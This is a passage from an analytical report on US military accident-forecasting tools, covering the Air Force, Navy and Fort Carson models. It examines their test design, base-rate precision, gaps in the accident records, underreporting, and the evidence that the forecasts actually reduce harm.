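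The Army team's test set had about 240 data points. Suppose an incident followed 50 of them within two weeks, and the model flagged 47 of those 50 along with 40 percent of the other 190. It would then have raised 76 false alarms, and its precision, the share of flags followed by an incident, would be 47 out of 123, or 38 percent. The Air Force tool has a lower false positive rate for on-duty Class A mishaps, about 25 percent, but its precision is only 0.4 percent. The Army team's false alarms may therefore be tolerable, but readers can't know unless the team publishes the counts.

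### Did the developers test on new data?

The Safety Center attributes its figures to "our testing" but does not describe the test. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Center obtained the Class A result using 12 years of data. The developers may well have reserved some of those years for testing. If they tested the model on the same 12 years of data it was trained on, part of the 82 percent reflects memorization of that data.

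It also matters how they held data back, and there are three common ways.

- **By date.** The developers train the model on, say, 2013 to 2023 and test it on 2024. This is closest to real use, because a commander always needs a forecast of a month that hasn't happened yet.
- **By unit.** They train it on 1,800 squadrons and test it on the other 600. This shows whether the patterns carry over to unfamiliar squadrons, but the model may still learn from the future, for example that accidents were low across the force in a certain spring.
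- **At random.** They shuffle all the squadron-months together and set some aside. A squadron's March can then be in the test while its February and April are in the training data.

The random method overstates a model's performance because squadrons change slowly. A squadron with 212 enlisted people and 9 percent officers in February will look almost the same in March. With enough trees, XGBoost can in effect identify that squadron and associate it with a tendency to have accidents. It would perform worse on a new squadron or one that had changed.

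Fort Carson's test has a further weakness if the team split its data at random, which its article does not specify. Each forecast covers two weeks, but the data are weekly, so neighbouring forecasts overlap. A fight on 16 October would count as an incident in the fortnight starting 7 October and again in the fortnight starting 14 October. If the first fortnight was in the training data and the second in the test data, the model was tested on an incident it had been trained on. Splitting by date, with a two-week gap between the training and test data, would prevent this.

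The Air Force's most striking result, that no Class A or B mishap followed a low rating, is somewhat suspect for the same reason. If the figures include off-duty accidents, about 38 people or groups a year had a Class A mishap on the road or on a hike, and none belonged to a squadron with a low rating. People with desk jobs have road accidents too, so unless the low-rated squadrons are tiny, it is hard to see how a model could achieve this on data it wasn't trained on. More likely, off-duty accidents don't count or the Center scored the model partly on its training data.

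Even an accurate count of zero accidents among low-rated squadrons would not mean they had zero risk. Suppose the Center tested the model on one held-out year, with about 86 serious on-duty accidents. If low-rated squadrons averaged three of these a year, they would still have none in about one year out of 20. A low rating is therefore not a good reason for a commander to skip the safety brief.

The Air Force already has the data for a cleaner test. Since January 2026 the tool has issued forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, so no accident in those months could have leaked into the forecast that preceded it. The Safety Center could count how many accidents followed each rating and publish the totals every year. One year would settle only part of the question, because with 34 Class A mishaps, a recall of 82 percent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Class E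 mishaps would give a firmer answer sooner because there are more of them.

### Would a simpler rule do as well?

When developers test a risk model on the whole force at once, they give it credit for finding differences that are obvious without machine learning, such as a squadron of fighter jets being more dangerous than a finance office.

The Air Force's accident counts show how much credit that might be. About 27 of the 34 on-duty Class A mishaps a year, or 79 percent, are in aviation. If squadrons that fly or maintain aircraft make up a quarter of the 2,400, rating that quarter "high" all year would catch about 79 percent of on-duty Class A mishaps, compared with the model's 82 percent. If they make up more than a quarter, this simple rule needs more flags and the model looks better by comparison. The Safety Center has published no such comparison, so the 82 percent figure isn't enough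 to determine how much the model adds.

Size produces a similar effect. If everyone in the Air Force had the same chance of a minor injury, a squadron of 400 would have four times as many injuries as a squadron of 100. A model could correctly rate the larger squadron high-risk every month without detecting any problem in it. The Safety Center's dashboard offers standardised rates on its page for exploring past accidents, but its headline forecast results are shares of all accidents, with no adjustment for unit size or flying hours.

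A commander needs a comparison with similar squadrons, or with the same squadron in other months. If the tool rates nearly every fighter squadron high all year, a commander learns nothing from the rating beyond the known risk of flying fighters. If it rates half of them high in a given month, and that half has 80 percent of the accidents, the rating gives the commander new information. Publishing recall and precision for flying squadrons alone would show which case is closer to the truth. The Safety Center plans a separate aviation model, which will make that test hard to avoid.

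Past accidents are another simple baseline for judging a model. Psichas and Ro, whose project covered the supply and support ships of Military Sealift Command, did compare their models with an alternative, called PRISM. They found that their best models beat it by a considerable margin, and they estimated that they could predict 82 percent of accidents. The match with the Air Force's figure is a coincidence. The ships have averaged only one Class A mishap a year over the past decade, so most of the accidents behind the estimate must have been less serious. The models were also built at the level of ship classes, so they may not help anyone pick out one ship within a class.

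Their best-performing method was logistic regression, which did better than a decision tree and relied most on recent accident counts. A safety officer could track those counts by hand. The counts alone might not predict accidents as well as the full model, but a more complicated model ought to beat them. At Fort Carson, the obvious baseline is the original alert, but the Modern War Institute article does not report how many more incidents XGBoost catches than the alert does for the same number of flags.

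### What the Navy's figures leave open

The Naval Safety Command states that it tested its models on unseen data, which the Air Force leaves less clear. The Navy is otherwise vaguer than the Air Force, and its information sheets for ships and squadrons don't give the share of units coloured red, the share of accidents that followed a red dot, or the share of red dots that were followed by an accident.

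A model can pass the Navy's test of telling a "Mishap Unit" from an "Excellent Unit" and still produce mostly false alarms at sea. The Naval Safety Command (2026) reports an average of four Class A mishaps a year on surface ships over fiscal years 2016 to 2025, or 1.35 per 100 ships. That is about one for every 890 months of a ship's service. At that rate, most flags would be false alarms even if a model flagged 90 percent of mishap units and only 10 percent of the others.

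1. In a test with 100 mishap units and 100 excellent ones, it raises 90 correct flags and 10 false ones. Precision is 90 percent.
2. In the real fleet, 100 Class A mishaps would be spread over about 89,000 ship-months.
3. The model flags 90 of the 100 months with an accident.
4. It also flags 10 percent of the remaining 88,900 months, which is 8,890 false alarms.
5. Precision is 90 out of 8,980, or 1 percent.

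The two cases use the same model and differ only in their mix of units. The fleet's real figure could be better or worse than this invented one. The Navy's main ship model covers only collisions, groundings and allisions, which are less common than Class A mishaps as a whole, but its training data may also include less serious mishaps. The Navy could clear this up by publishing a small table of outcomes for each risk colour.

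### When a weak warning is worth acting on

A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 may still deserve a response, depending on what the response costs and what it might prevent. Scripps News counted more than 300 Class A aviation accidents across the services since 2020, with more than $8 billion in losses and at least 180 deaths. The losses average roughly $27 million an accident, without putting a value on the lives.

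In the aviation row for the Air Force, 1 high rating in 325 precedes a Class A mishap. If responding to a flag prevented one in ten of the accidents that would otherwise follow, the Air Force would have to respond to 3,250 flags to prevent one accident. The one in ten is an invented figure, and whether responses work at all is a separate question. Dividing $27 million by 3,250 gives about $8,000, so any response that costs less than that would save money on equipment alone. At $2.5 million, the Class A minimum for damage, the limit would be about $770.

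Many useful responses to a flag cost less than $8,000. An experienced supervisor can spend a few hours watching the night shift, or the commander can ask who is covering for the people on leave. Fort Carson's "care surge" is another example. Even if four in five visits come in a week when nothing would have happened, they still give the chaplain a chance to meet soldiers.

Cancelling training would far exceed that budget. If every squadron stood down whenever its rating was high, the Air Force would lose 7,200 squadron-months a year, a quarter of the total. Even if this prevented all 22 aviation Class A mishaps in those months, the Air Force would lose about 325 squadron-months for each mishap prevented, or 27 years of one squadron's training. Some of those accidents would only move to a later month, and crews who hadn't flown for weeks would come back less practised. A squadron rated high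 mainly because it flies in summer would stand down every summer.

The rating is also too coarse to justify cancelling a particular flight, because it doesn't single out any one activity. A commander can reasonably respond to a high rating by checking the crew list for Tuesday's night flight. If two of the pilots haven't flown at night for months, that is a good reason to cancel the flight, whatever the rating.

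## What do accident records and models miss?

The accuracy figures so far assume that the accident records are right. Some accidents never reach a database, and others are recorded with the wrong severity or no cause. A unit that expects its reports to count against it has a reason to file fewer. A model can also use only the facts that someone chose to collect, from a period that may not resemble the present.

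### Gaps in the records

In August 2017 the Pentagon and the services' safety centres agreed on 35 facts to record about aviation accidents. By the following May, the centres were still not collecting 10 to 17 of them in a standard form, depending on the service, according to GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018). For example, the centres were supposed to classify each accident using 20 standard types, such as a midair collision or a wildlife strike, but the Army picked up to three from its own list of 102, according to Jackman's *Military SDCPS* (2018). Staff in the Secretary of Defense's office then had to translate the Army's entries, which took time and risked adding errors.

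None of the centres sent that office information on human factors, because the centres and the office disagreed about who should analyse causes. The office could count accidents across the services but couldn't look for shared patterns in the mistakes behind them.

Some facts were missing from the accident records, and the pattern of omissions could mislead a model. An Air Force Safety Center official told GAO that investigators might not record a pilot's recent flying hours if they thought the hours had nothing to do with the accident. Suppose 20 of 100 accidents involve pilots who have flown little lately, and investigators record the hours in 18 of those cases but in only 22 of the other 80. Of the 40 pilots with recorded hours, 45 percent have flown little, compared with 20 percent across all 100 accidents. A model trained on those records would exaggerate the danger of low flying hours.

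The Department of Defense has fixed much of this. GAO closed two of its three recommendations after the department reported that all its safety systems had adopted common data standards in April 2024, with training data included. The third, which would settle the Secretary's access to human-factors data, is still open, although the department expected to finish the necessary rule by December 2025.

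However, new standards don't fix old records. The Air Force tested its forecasts on 12 years of accidents, and at most two of those years can fall after April 2024. The mismatch between services matters less for a model that uses one service's records than for a Pentagon-wide model, but blank entries affect both. In 2023 Army officials told GAO that accident narratives might be missing because people had entered the data wrongly, nobody had forwarded the final report, or the entries had disappeared when the Army moved to a new system.

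The Navy took on a similar move in 2026. Its Risk Management Information system, or RMI, has handled accident reports since 2020, but inspections, medical monitoring and other safety records stayed in separate programs and shipyard databases. The Naval Safety Command's *Risk Management Information implementation timeline announced* (2026) sets out three stages:

- **1 January:** investigations, inspections, hazard tracking and several smaller modules
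- **1 March:** personnel management and medical surveillance
- **1 May:** respiratory protection and high-risk training, after which nobody may enter safety information in any other system

The Navy adopted these stages after a 42-day government shutdown delayed development and the transfer of old data, according to Federal News Network's *Navy adjusts rollout of enterprise safety reporting system after shutdown delays*. Commands may still consult the old systems until the Navy has moved and checked the historical records. The Navy built RMI on the Air Force's accident system, which four of the five services share, and it requires about 137 facts per report. That should make the services' new records easier to compare.

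Britain's experience suggests that a single reporting system can introduce new errors. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) has been replacing separately developed databases with one called MySafety, which the Army adopted in January 2022. The Army's safety centre used to coordinate the entry of reports, but users now choose from menus themselves, and a larger share of incidents are recorded as minor. Statisticians who read the written descriptions estimated that about 5 to 10 percent of these minor incidents belonged in a more serious category, according to the MOD's *Background Quality Report*.

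That error is bigger than it sounds because minor incidents are so common. If an army recorded 1,000 minor injuries and 100 serious ones, a 5 to 10 percent error would leave another 50 to 100 serious injuries recorded as minor. A model trained on those records to forecast serious injuries would then treat up to half of them as non-events.

Staffing problems can also make accident records incomplete. Recorded injuries and illnesses in the British forces fell noticeably in 2012/13, which the MOD explained by a staffing problem that had delayed the entry of Army incidents. Anyone who trained a model on those figures without reading the MOD's note would have mistaken the missing records for a safer year.

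Records of near misses could help make up for the small number of serious accidents, but the US services also scatter these records across separate systems. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation CNA, consulted experts on six service systems for a study of how the Pentagon handles near misses. One system covers bird strikes and aviation hazards, another parachute and airdrop malfunctions, and a third the Navy's cranes.

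### The gearbox and the staffing table

Even complete accident records wouldn't make up for other data a model lacks. The Air Force tool still has only past accidents and staffing data, with no direct data on tempo, maintenance or medical readiness. The Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane, shows what such a model can miss. Four fatal Osprey accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members.

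*Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), breaks down the 242 causes that the services reported for serious Osprey accidents. Of these, 138 were human errors in operating the aircraft, and 73 were failures of the airframe, engine or other components. One accident can have several causes, and defence officials said Osprey accidents often combine a failed part with a human mistake.

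The Osprey programme office already knew about many of the mechanical risks. It had identified 79 risks since 2010, and as of June 2025 it had not fully dealt with 34 of them. It had neither analysed nor responded to 19 of these and was still monitoring the other 15, including six general hazards of military flying such as bird strikes. Without those six, the typical unresolved risk was about nine years old, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025).

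An Osprey crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023. Investigators found that the programme office had not shared the results of earlier risk assessments of the proprotor gearbox, which limited the services' chances to change their guidance and training.

Two Osprey squadrons could have equally experienced crews, equally well-staffed maintenance sections and commanders who arrived in the same month, while one has several aircraft with badly worn gearboxes. A forecast based on staffing data would be the same for both, at least until one had an accident. Maintenance records could reveal the wear.

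A weakness in the Osprey's design would be harder to handle because every Osprey squadron would share it. A model could learn to rate them all as high risk, but that rating would never change and would warn each commander about a problem that no squadron can fix. The people who can act are the engineers, the officials who fund new parts and the senior officers who grounded the fleet for more than three months after the Japan crash.

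Staffing data would still have been useful. At the Osprey units GAO visited, maintainers described heavy workloads and a poor match between people's skills and the work, and aircrew said new pilots were qualifying faster than in earlier years. The units had raised these as top safety concerns. Moldafsky reports that the programme office's process excluded them because personnel and training are the services' responsibility. A staffing model, however, leaves out mechanical problems such as gearbox faults.

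GAO recommended that the programme assess both kinds of risk together. The Department of Defense agreed, but this recommendation and the other four in the report were still open in July 2026.

### When the past stops being a guide

A forecast relies on the coming month resembling the months in its training data, but accident figures can change greatly from one period to the next.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
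|---|---|---|---|
| Serious Air Force Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 50.6 (2015 to 2022) | 88.7 (2023 and 2024) | +75% |
| Serious Marine Corps Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 8.6 (2015 to 2022) | 13.9 (2023 and 2024) | +62% |
| Navy Class A aviation mishaps | 8 (2024) | 14 (2025) | +75% |
| Class A aviation mishaps, all services | 54 (2024) | 39 (2025) | −28% |
| Special operations training accidents | 259 a year (average, 2012 to 2022) | about 120 (2020) | −54% |

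The Osprey rates come from Moldafsky's testimony, and the special operations figures come from GAO. Defense News' *Recent data shows significant spike in US military aircraft accidents* (2025) gives the Navy's numbers, and Air & Space Forces Magazine compiled the totals for all services.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The Navy's rise, for example, amounts to six accidents. The Osprey figures are harder to attribute to chance. At their earlier rates, the two services would have had about 10 or 11 serious accidents in 2023 and 2024, but they had 18. Chance alone would produce a jump that large in only about one in 40 such periods. However, Congress asked for a review because of the crashes, and a search for periods with many accidents will find some that were due to chance.

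The table measures changes in accidents, and none of these figures tests a forecasting model, but they give an idea of the likely error. A model that had correctly estimated the Osprey's risk up to 2022 would have predicted about 60 percent as many serious accidents as followed.

How much this matters depends on what people use the forecast for. If every squadron's risk rose by half, the model's percentages would be too low, but it would still rank the squadrons correctly, and an inspector could keep using the ranking. If the risk rose for only one type of aircraft, the ranking would be wrong too.

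The Air Force tool is especially vulnerable to changes in when squadrons fly because its strongest risk drivers are usually seasonal. If a squadron normally flies most in July and a war moves its busiest month to February, a model trained on peacetime data will show its commander the highest risk in the wrong half of the year. By late May 2026 the Air Force had already lost 14 aircraft that year, more than its annual average over the past decade, and Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the toll to the war in Iran.

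Recent accident counts can mislead in the same way. Officials told GAO that special operations accidents may have risen after the 2020 pandemic restrictions because people were trying to make up for lost time and knowledge. A unit coming out of those restrictions would have had a clean recent record largely because it had hardly trained, and its people would have been out of practice.

The Air Force tool's monthly updates will correct some of these errors, but slowly, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose ten squadrons receive a new aircraft that makes them five times as dangerous as the average squadron. At the on-duty Class A rate worked out earlier, about 1 in 847 per squadron per month, the ten squadrons would have roughly 0.7 such accidents in a year. There is about an even chance that they would have none, in which case twelve monthly updates would add no data on serious accidents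 in the new aircraft. Until then, the commander would have to rely on test pilots, engineers and the manufacturer's warnings.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Forecasts that use past incidents also give units a reason to hide them. A recent accident can count against a squadron when senior officers compare Air Force ratings. Most captains would probably welcome the help that Fort Carson's email alert can bring, but one who feared looking like a poor leader could avoid the alert by dealing with a drunken fight informally.

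Biggs and Russell, in *Safety underreporting during naval operations*, analysed an anonymous, voluntary survey of more than 11,000 active-duty service members and found that about 30 percent had failed to report safety incidents. The most consistent predictor of underreporting was having reported incidents before. Each additional report was associated with a 65 percent increase in the likelihood of leaving an incident unreported.

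There are at least two plausible explanations. People may stop reporting after seeing their reports lead to nothing, and the Naval Safety Command's *Tackling Naval Enterprise Underreporting* acknowledges that the Navy can leave minor hazards unfixed for years because it lacks the money for repairs. Or people in dangerous jobs may see more incidents, so they both report more and leave more unreported. Either way, the missing reports would tend to come from the places where the most goes wrong.

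The Naval Safety Command also gives an example from its own records, an August 2022 briefing on the Navy's regional maintenance centres that counted 508 fires when the official reporting system had 203. The briefing warned that the centres reported fires inconsistently and that ships had trouble connecting to the official system, so not all of the gap was concealment. The civilian studies that the command cites found other reasons people didn't report injuries, including that they feared reprisal, felt pressure to get work done or thought the injury was too slight to matter.

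These findings show how unreliable a unit's incident count can be as a measure of its safety. They don't show that forecasts make under-reporting worse, because the fire count predates the Air Force tool by more than three years and the naval survey didn't concern forecasts.

If two ships each have ten small fires a year, but one crew reports eight and the other reports three, a model that relies on past reports will rate the ship with the more honest crew as more dangerous. Testing the model on held-out data won't expose the mistake, because that crew will probably report more fires next year as well. The model's forecasts will match the records, even though they reflect the crews' honesty as much as their safety.

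Underreporting mainly affects minor incidents. A squadron can't hide a destroyed aircraft or a death, so counts of Class A mishaps should be close to complete. Developers could therefore check whether units that report many minor incidents later have more Class A mishaps. If they don't, the number of minor reports may depend more on how readily units report than on how much danger they face.

Supporters of standardised reporting reasonably argue that it makes concealment easier to notice, because gaps stand out when every unit must use the same system and fill in the same fields. The Naval Safety Command told Federal News Network that RMI will bring "full visibility and transparency of the data". Better systems seem to increase reporting, as they did for minor accidents in the US Army. MySafety also led to more reports in Britain, although the UK Defence Journal notes that the MOD still acknowledges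 some under-reporting.

However, reports can also increase without any increase in danger. The British Army moved to MySafety almost three years before the Royal Air Force. If easier reporting through the new software raised the Army's count during that time, a model covering both services could have overestimated the Army's risk.

A standard form still depends on someone deciding to fill it in. Data collected for other purposes are harder to manipulate. The Navy's ship model already gets time under way from fuel-use records, which a captain cannot easily alter to get a better risk rating. Clinic visits and repair orders could similarly be used to check accident reports. If a clinic treats six broken ankles from one company and the safety system lists only one, someone should find out why the other five are missing.

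## Do the forecasts reduce accidents and other harm?

Only the Army's tool has a published field result, which covers serious incident reports in general, not just training accidents. In their Modern War Institute article, Bate, Hightower and Gage estimated that the tool cut these reports by 10 to 20 percent in one Fort Carson brigade in 2024. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single brigade and the tool's own developers, and several other things could have caused the drop. By early December 2026, neither the Air Force nor the Navy had published evidence that its forecasts had prevented any accidents.

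### The Fort Carson pilot

The brigade responded to some of the tool's email alerts with "care surges", or visits by chaplains and counsellors. Captain Dalton Mills, whose company received one of the first alerts, told DVIDS that the tool brings commanders help without their having to ask for it. He added that its long-term effects would take time to see.

The team estimated that the brigade avoided roughly 50 harmful events over the year, about 20 of them suicide-related, from suicidal thoughts to attempts. If those 50 were 10 to 20 percent of the total, the brigade would otherwise have had 250 to 500 reports.

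The estimate is high for care surges alone. With about a dozen surges a year, each would have had to prevent about four incidents. A company with a 20 percent weekly risk has roughly one incident every five weeks, so a single visit would have had to keep it free of incidents for about 20 weeks. Leaders may have prevented many incidents by acting on the email without calling in the specialists. If they didn't, the estimate probably includes the effect of something besides the tool.

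### How the team made the estimate

Bate told Defense One that the team used a difference-in-differences model, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group. The team has not published its counts, so the numbers here are invented to match its result.

| | Reports in 2023 | Reports in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade with alerts | 280 | 250 | −30 |
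| Average of brigades without alerts | 290 | 310 | +20 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −50 |

Without the tool, incidents in the first brigade would presumably have risen by 20, to 300, as they did in the others. It had 250, so the tool prevented an estimated 50 incidents, or 17 percent. The two groups don't need to start at the same level, and anything that affects all the brigades equally, such as a new alcohol policy across the base, cancels out.

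The method assumes that without the alerts, the brigades' reports would have changed by the same amount. That is a strong assumption because army brigades take turns going on long exercises and deployments. Soldiers who spend two months in the field have few chances to drive drunk, so if the alert brigade was away more than the others in 2024, its reports would have fallen anyway.

### Other explanations for the fall

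Bad runs usually end by themselves. If a company with a 20 percent weekly risk has two reports in three weeks, it will average about 0.6 in the next three, a drop of 70 percent, even if nobody visits. This is regression to the mean, in which a unit chosen at an unusually bad moment will probably look better soon after. In a study that followed only the alerted companies, the whole drop would look like the chaplain's doing. The comparison with other brigades largely solves this problem, because their companies have bad runs that end too.

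The method doesn't solve the problem if the whole brigade had an unusually bad year before the pilot. Bate told DVIDS that the project grew out of a stream of reports from one company in Bate's battalion. In the invented example, suppose 30 of the brigade's 280 reports in 2023 were due to bad luck. Its normal level would be 250, and the general rise of 20 would bring that to 270 in 2024. The tool would then have prevented 20 incidents, but the method would still give an estimate of 50.

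A fall in reports also doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. Soldiers who had thoughts of suicide and needed immediate treatment accounted for 30 percent of the serious incident reports at Fort Carson, according to Stars and Stripes. Commanders can report such thoughts only if they learn of them. A visiting counsellor may persuade more soldiers to speak up, which would raise the count even as more soldiers got help. A chaplain might lower it, because Army chaplains keep what soldiers tell them confidential. Captains in the alert brigade also had a reason to deal with minor trouble informally rather than report it. The control group can't correct for these effects, since only one brigade had the alerts and the visits.

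Fort Carson was also replacing its emailed Word documents with an online form at about this time. If all the brigades switched together and reacted the same way, the comparison removes the effect of the switch. But the brigades may not have kept equally complete records before then. A captain in the alert brigade had logged its reports since 2021, while Lieutenant Colonel Nate Platz, who commanded a battalion in another of the division's brigades, told Defense One that nobody stored this information for analysis before Bate's model. If the control brigades' older records were incomplete, their number of reports would seem to rise in 2024, which would make the tool look more effective than it was.

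From early 2024 the division was also testing a programme that offered some newly arrived soldiers a questionnaire about stresses in their lives and directed them to help such as financial counselling. According to Stars and Stripes, about 1 in 130 screened soldiers were later reported for suicidal thoughts, compared with 1 in 60 in a control group. For all other serious incidents, the figures were 1 in 60 and 1 in 26. If the alert brigade received more of the screened soldiers than other brigades did, some of its improvement came from the questionnaire.

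The questionnaire's apparent effect is larger than the alert's, which suggests that asking soldiers directly could do more good than forecasting which company is at risk. But the group sizes weren't reported, and soldiers who agree to answer personal questions may differ from those who don't.

Chance could also account for an apparent reduction. With three control brigades and independent reports, the margin of error on the example's 50 prevented incidents would be about 53 either way, so the true effect could be zero. In practice the margin would be wider, because some reports come in clusters. Bate told Defense One in 2024 that a preliminary analysis had found a slight but statistically significant reduction. That could be misleading if the team treated its 37 companies as 37 separate tests, since they shared a brigade commander and probably had similar training schedules. More control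 brigades would help a little, but showing whether the result repeats would require more brigades with alerts.

Finally, the developers evaluated their own tool. Nothing suggests dishonesty, but an analyst has to choose the start date, the control brigades and the types of incident to count, and different reasonable choices can give different results. If the team published monthly counts for each brigade, outsiders could test other choices. Until then, the pilot is a good reason to run a larger trial, but the 10 to 20 percent figure is too uncertain to use in planning.

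### Why changing a risk driver may not help

If the alerts did help, it was probably because they got leaders to pay attention. The newer tools also give commanders a list of risk drivers. The model has only learned that these factors tend to accompany accidents, so a commander who changes one won't necessarily reduce the risk.

The share of officers in a squadron is the clearest example of a driver of the forecast that nobody should try to change, because it probably just reflects whether the squadron flies. A squadron commander also has little control over it, since the service decides which posts a squadron has. Replacing officers with sergeants could even do harm if it lowered the predicted risk and led someone to cancel an inspection.

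The effect of a commander's time in post is harder to judge. Pick told Air & Space Forces Magazine that new commanders raise the risk because they don't know the mission yet. That is plausible, but other factors may contribute. If a squadron usually gets its new commander in summer and also flies most in summer, the model may attribute some of the season's risk to the new commander. A service may also replace a commander because the squadron is already in trouble.

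A new commander can't gain experience any faster, but the wing can arrange a longer handover, keep an experienced deputy in place, or move the hardest exercise out of the first month. These steps should help if inexperience is the cause, and they do little harm if it isn't. It is less clear that longer tours would help. Extending them from two years to three would cut the number of new commanders by a third, but it would also add months at the end, when Pick says commanders can get too comfortable.

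The ratio of sergeants to junior soldiers is the most promising of these drivers. Bate, Hightower and Gage argue that sergeants live and work close to young soldiers and can notice money trouble or a failing marriage early. They concluded that effective supervision protects a unit, but they measured how many sergeants a company had, not how well those sergeants supervised. Companies with many sergeants may also do different work and have older soldiers, and sorting companies into combat, support and headquarters units removes only part of that difference.

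The evidence for the ratio is also weaker than the dataset's size suggests. The 800 or so data points cover 28 weeks, which works out at about 29 companies. A company's ratio changes little in half a year, so the finding depends mostly on comparisons between companies.

A company commander can't create sergeants, and although a brigade commander can transfer them, every company that gains one leaves another short. Transfers would reduce the total number of incidents only if an extra sergeant does more good in a company that has few. An easier option is to make better use of the sergeants already there, by sending fewer away on other duties at once or having more in the barracks at weekends. This would probably help if supervision is what matters, but the model wasn't used to test it.

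### No proven reduction in the Air Force or Navy

The Air Force Safety Center publishes the share of accidents that followed a high rating, but this doesn't show whether accidents became less common once commanders could see the ratings. Accident totals don't show this either, because they had already reached a ten-year low in fiscal year 2025, before the Air Force released the tool.

Totals since then have been mixed. In late May 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 11 Class A mishaps so far in 2026 and the lowest rate per flight hour this decade. By late July, the Scripps News count had passed the total for all of fiscal 2025. The two counts may not cover the same events. Still, anyone judging the tool by such totals could have reached opposite conclusions in May and July.

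The Navy's record looks worse. The Naval Safety Command issued its current descriptions of the ship and aviation models in September 2025. In fiscal year 2026, which began the next month, the Navy had 16 Class A aviation mishaps and 11 afloat, both the highest in at least a decade, according to AVweb's *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that aviation mishaps had also jumped the year before, although accidents aboard ships had dropped slightly.

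The Navy was also working much harder, including in a war with Iran, so these figures don't show that the models failed. It might have had even more accidents without the models, but there is no way to tell because no similar group of ships and squadrons went without them.

One of the year's accidents shows how little a correct warning might change. The destroyer *Truxtun* collided with a supply ship in the Caribbean in February 2026, shortly after leaving Norfolk. The Navy had sent it out again just after it came home from another deployment, according to WVTF's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* (2026). The Navy's ship model looks for abrupt changes in activity and learns from collisions, so it could well have given the *Truxtun* a red dot, though the Navy hasn't disclosed the ship's rating. But only the senior officers who set the schedule, not the captain,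 could have kept the ship in port, and they had commitments to meet.

### A trial that would measure the effect

The best way to find out whether forecasts prevent accidents is to introduce them gradually and let chance decide who gets them first. It is too late to do this with the Air Force's existing dashboard, which almost anyone in the service can open. But the Safety Center could release its planned aviation model in stages:

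1. Analysts divide the flying wings at random into four groups.
2. Every month they calculate a rating for every flying squadron, including those whose commanders can't see it yet.
3. The first group gets access in January, and another group gets it every six months.
4. Until the last group joins, analysts compare squadrons that have access with squadrons that are still waiting.
5. They also record what commanders do after a high rating, because a forecast that nobody acts on can't prevent anything.

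A war or a bad winter would affect squadrons with and without access in the same months, so it would not distort the comparison as it does the yearly totals. Analysts should randomise whole wings because a wing commander who sees one squadron's rating may move experienced supervisors to it from another. Analysts would also have ratings for the waiting squadrons, hidden from commanders, so they could compare high-rated squadrons with and without access to account for regression to the mean.

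No one knows whether the warnings work, which weakens the objection some officers may have to withholding one that could save a life. A gradual release also delays access by 18 months at most, and new software often reaches units in stages anyway.

The bigger difficulty is that serious accidents are rare. The table shows roughly how long a trial would have to run to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect if only half the Air Force had forecasts. It uses the on-duty averages from earlier and the same invented figure for Class E mishaps.

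| Accidents counted | Number a year | To detect a 10% fall | To detect a 20% fall | To detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 34 | 88 years | 21 years | 3 years |
| Class A and B | 86 | 35 years | 8 years | 1 year |
| Class E | 5,000 | 7 months | 7 weeks | 1 week |

A staggered release would take longer than this because the number of squadrons still waiting keeps shrinking. The Air Force therefore can't expect to measure a modest fall in deaths or destroyed aircraft before the model is obsolete. It could measure a fall in minor accidents within a year, which would also cover every season. That would be useful, but it wouldn't prove that fatal crashes had fallen. Serious accidents can have a different mix of causes from minor ones, as they did in GAO's special operations data.

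The trial should also separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the response. If chaplains and safety inspectors help equally wherever they are sent, a brigade could get the same benefit by rotating them among its companies, without a model. Analysts could test this by sending some teams to units rated high-risk and others to units picked at random. The forecast is worth having only if the visits to high-risk units prevent more harm.

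The Army could get an answer much sooner than the Air Force because serious incident reports are so common. If a brigade's yearly total typically differs by about 10 percent from what its past record suggests, a one-year trial with alerts in ten brigades and none in another ten could detect a 15 percent fall. The Army has run a controlled study of a prevention tool before. In *Suicide behavior results from the U.S. Army's suicide prevention leadership tool study*, Curley, Duffy and colleagues describe a 12-month evaluation in units from two divisions, which tested whether those given the tool had better outcomes on suicidal behaviour than a control group. It ran from May 2019 to June 2020, so the pandemic began before it ended. This would have made a before-and-after comparison almost impossible to interpret, but the control group went through the pandemic too.

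## Can a model tell which trainees will be injured?

A model can identify trainees at higher risk of injury, but it misses many who get hurt and flags many who don't. Models tested on large groups of soldiers and recruits score an injured person above an uninjured one about seven times in ten. Wearable heat sensors can give a few minutes' warning of heat stroke, though one device missed eight of ten cases on a US Air Force course. A commander who acts on one person's score may change that person's training, medical care or career.

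### A questionnaire for new arrivals

Between December 2020 and March 2022, 4,222 soldiers joining a US Army airborne division answered questions about their sleep, nicotine use, past injuries and last fitness test. They also tried three sets of movements, including a squat and jump, and reported whether any hurt. Staff could screen 150 soldiers in about half an hour. In *A machine learning framework to classify musculoskeletal injury risk groups*, Bird, Roach and colleagues (2024) combined the answers with personnel records and checked who was diagnosed with a muscle, bone or joint injury in the next year. They built their models on three-quarters of the 3,950 soldiers with complete data and tested the models on the other 987.

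They used survival models, which estimate how long someone is likely to go without an injury. The same model can therefore give a risk for 30, 90, 180 or 365 days. The best one was Cox regression, which estimates each soldier's hazard, meaning the rate at which similar soldiers who are still unhurt get injured:

hazard at time t = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard for a reference soldier. The facts (x) and weights (b) work as they do in logistic regression, except that each fact multiplies the hazard instead of the odds. An injury in the past year multiplied the hazard by 1.5, being a woman by 1.6, pain in two of the movement tests by 1.9, and pain in all three by 2.2. A woman with a recent injury therefore has 2.4 times the hazard (1.6 × 1.5) of a man without one, if they are otherwise alike. If he has a 75 percent chance of getting through 180 days uninjured, her chance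 is 0.75 to the power of 2.4, or about 50 percent.

A random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, did slightly worse than Cox regression at 180 days, and a single tree did clearly worse. Bird and colleagues then sorted the 987 test soldiers into quarters by predicted risk. The counts below are calculated from their published injury rates and standard errors.

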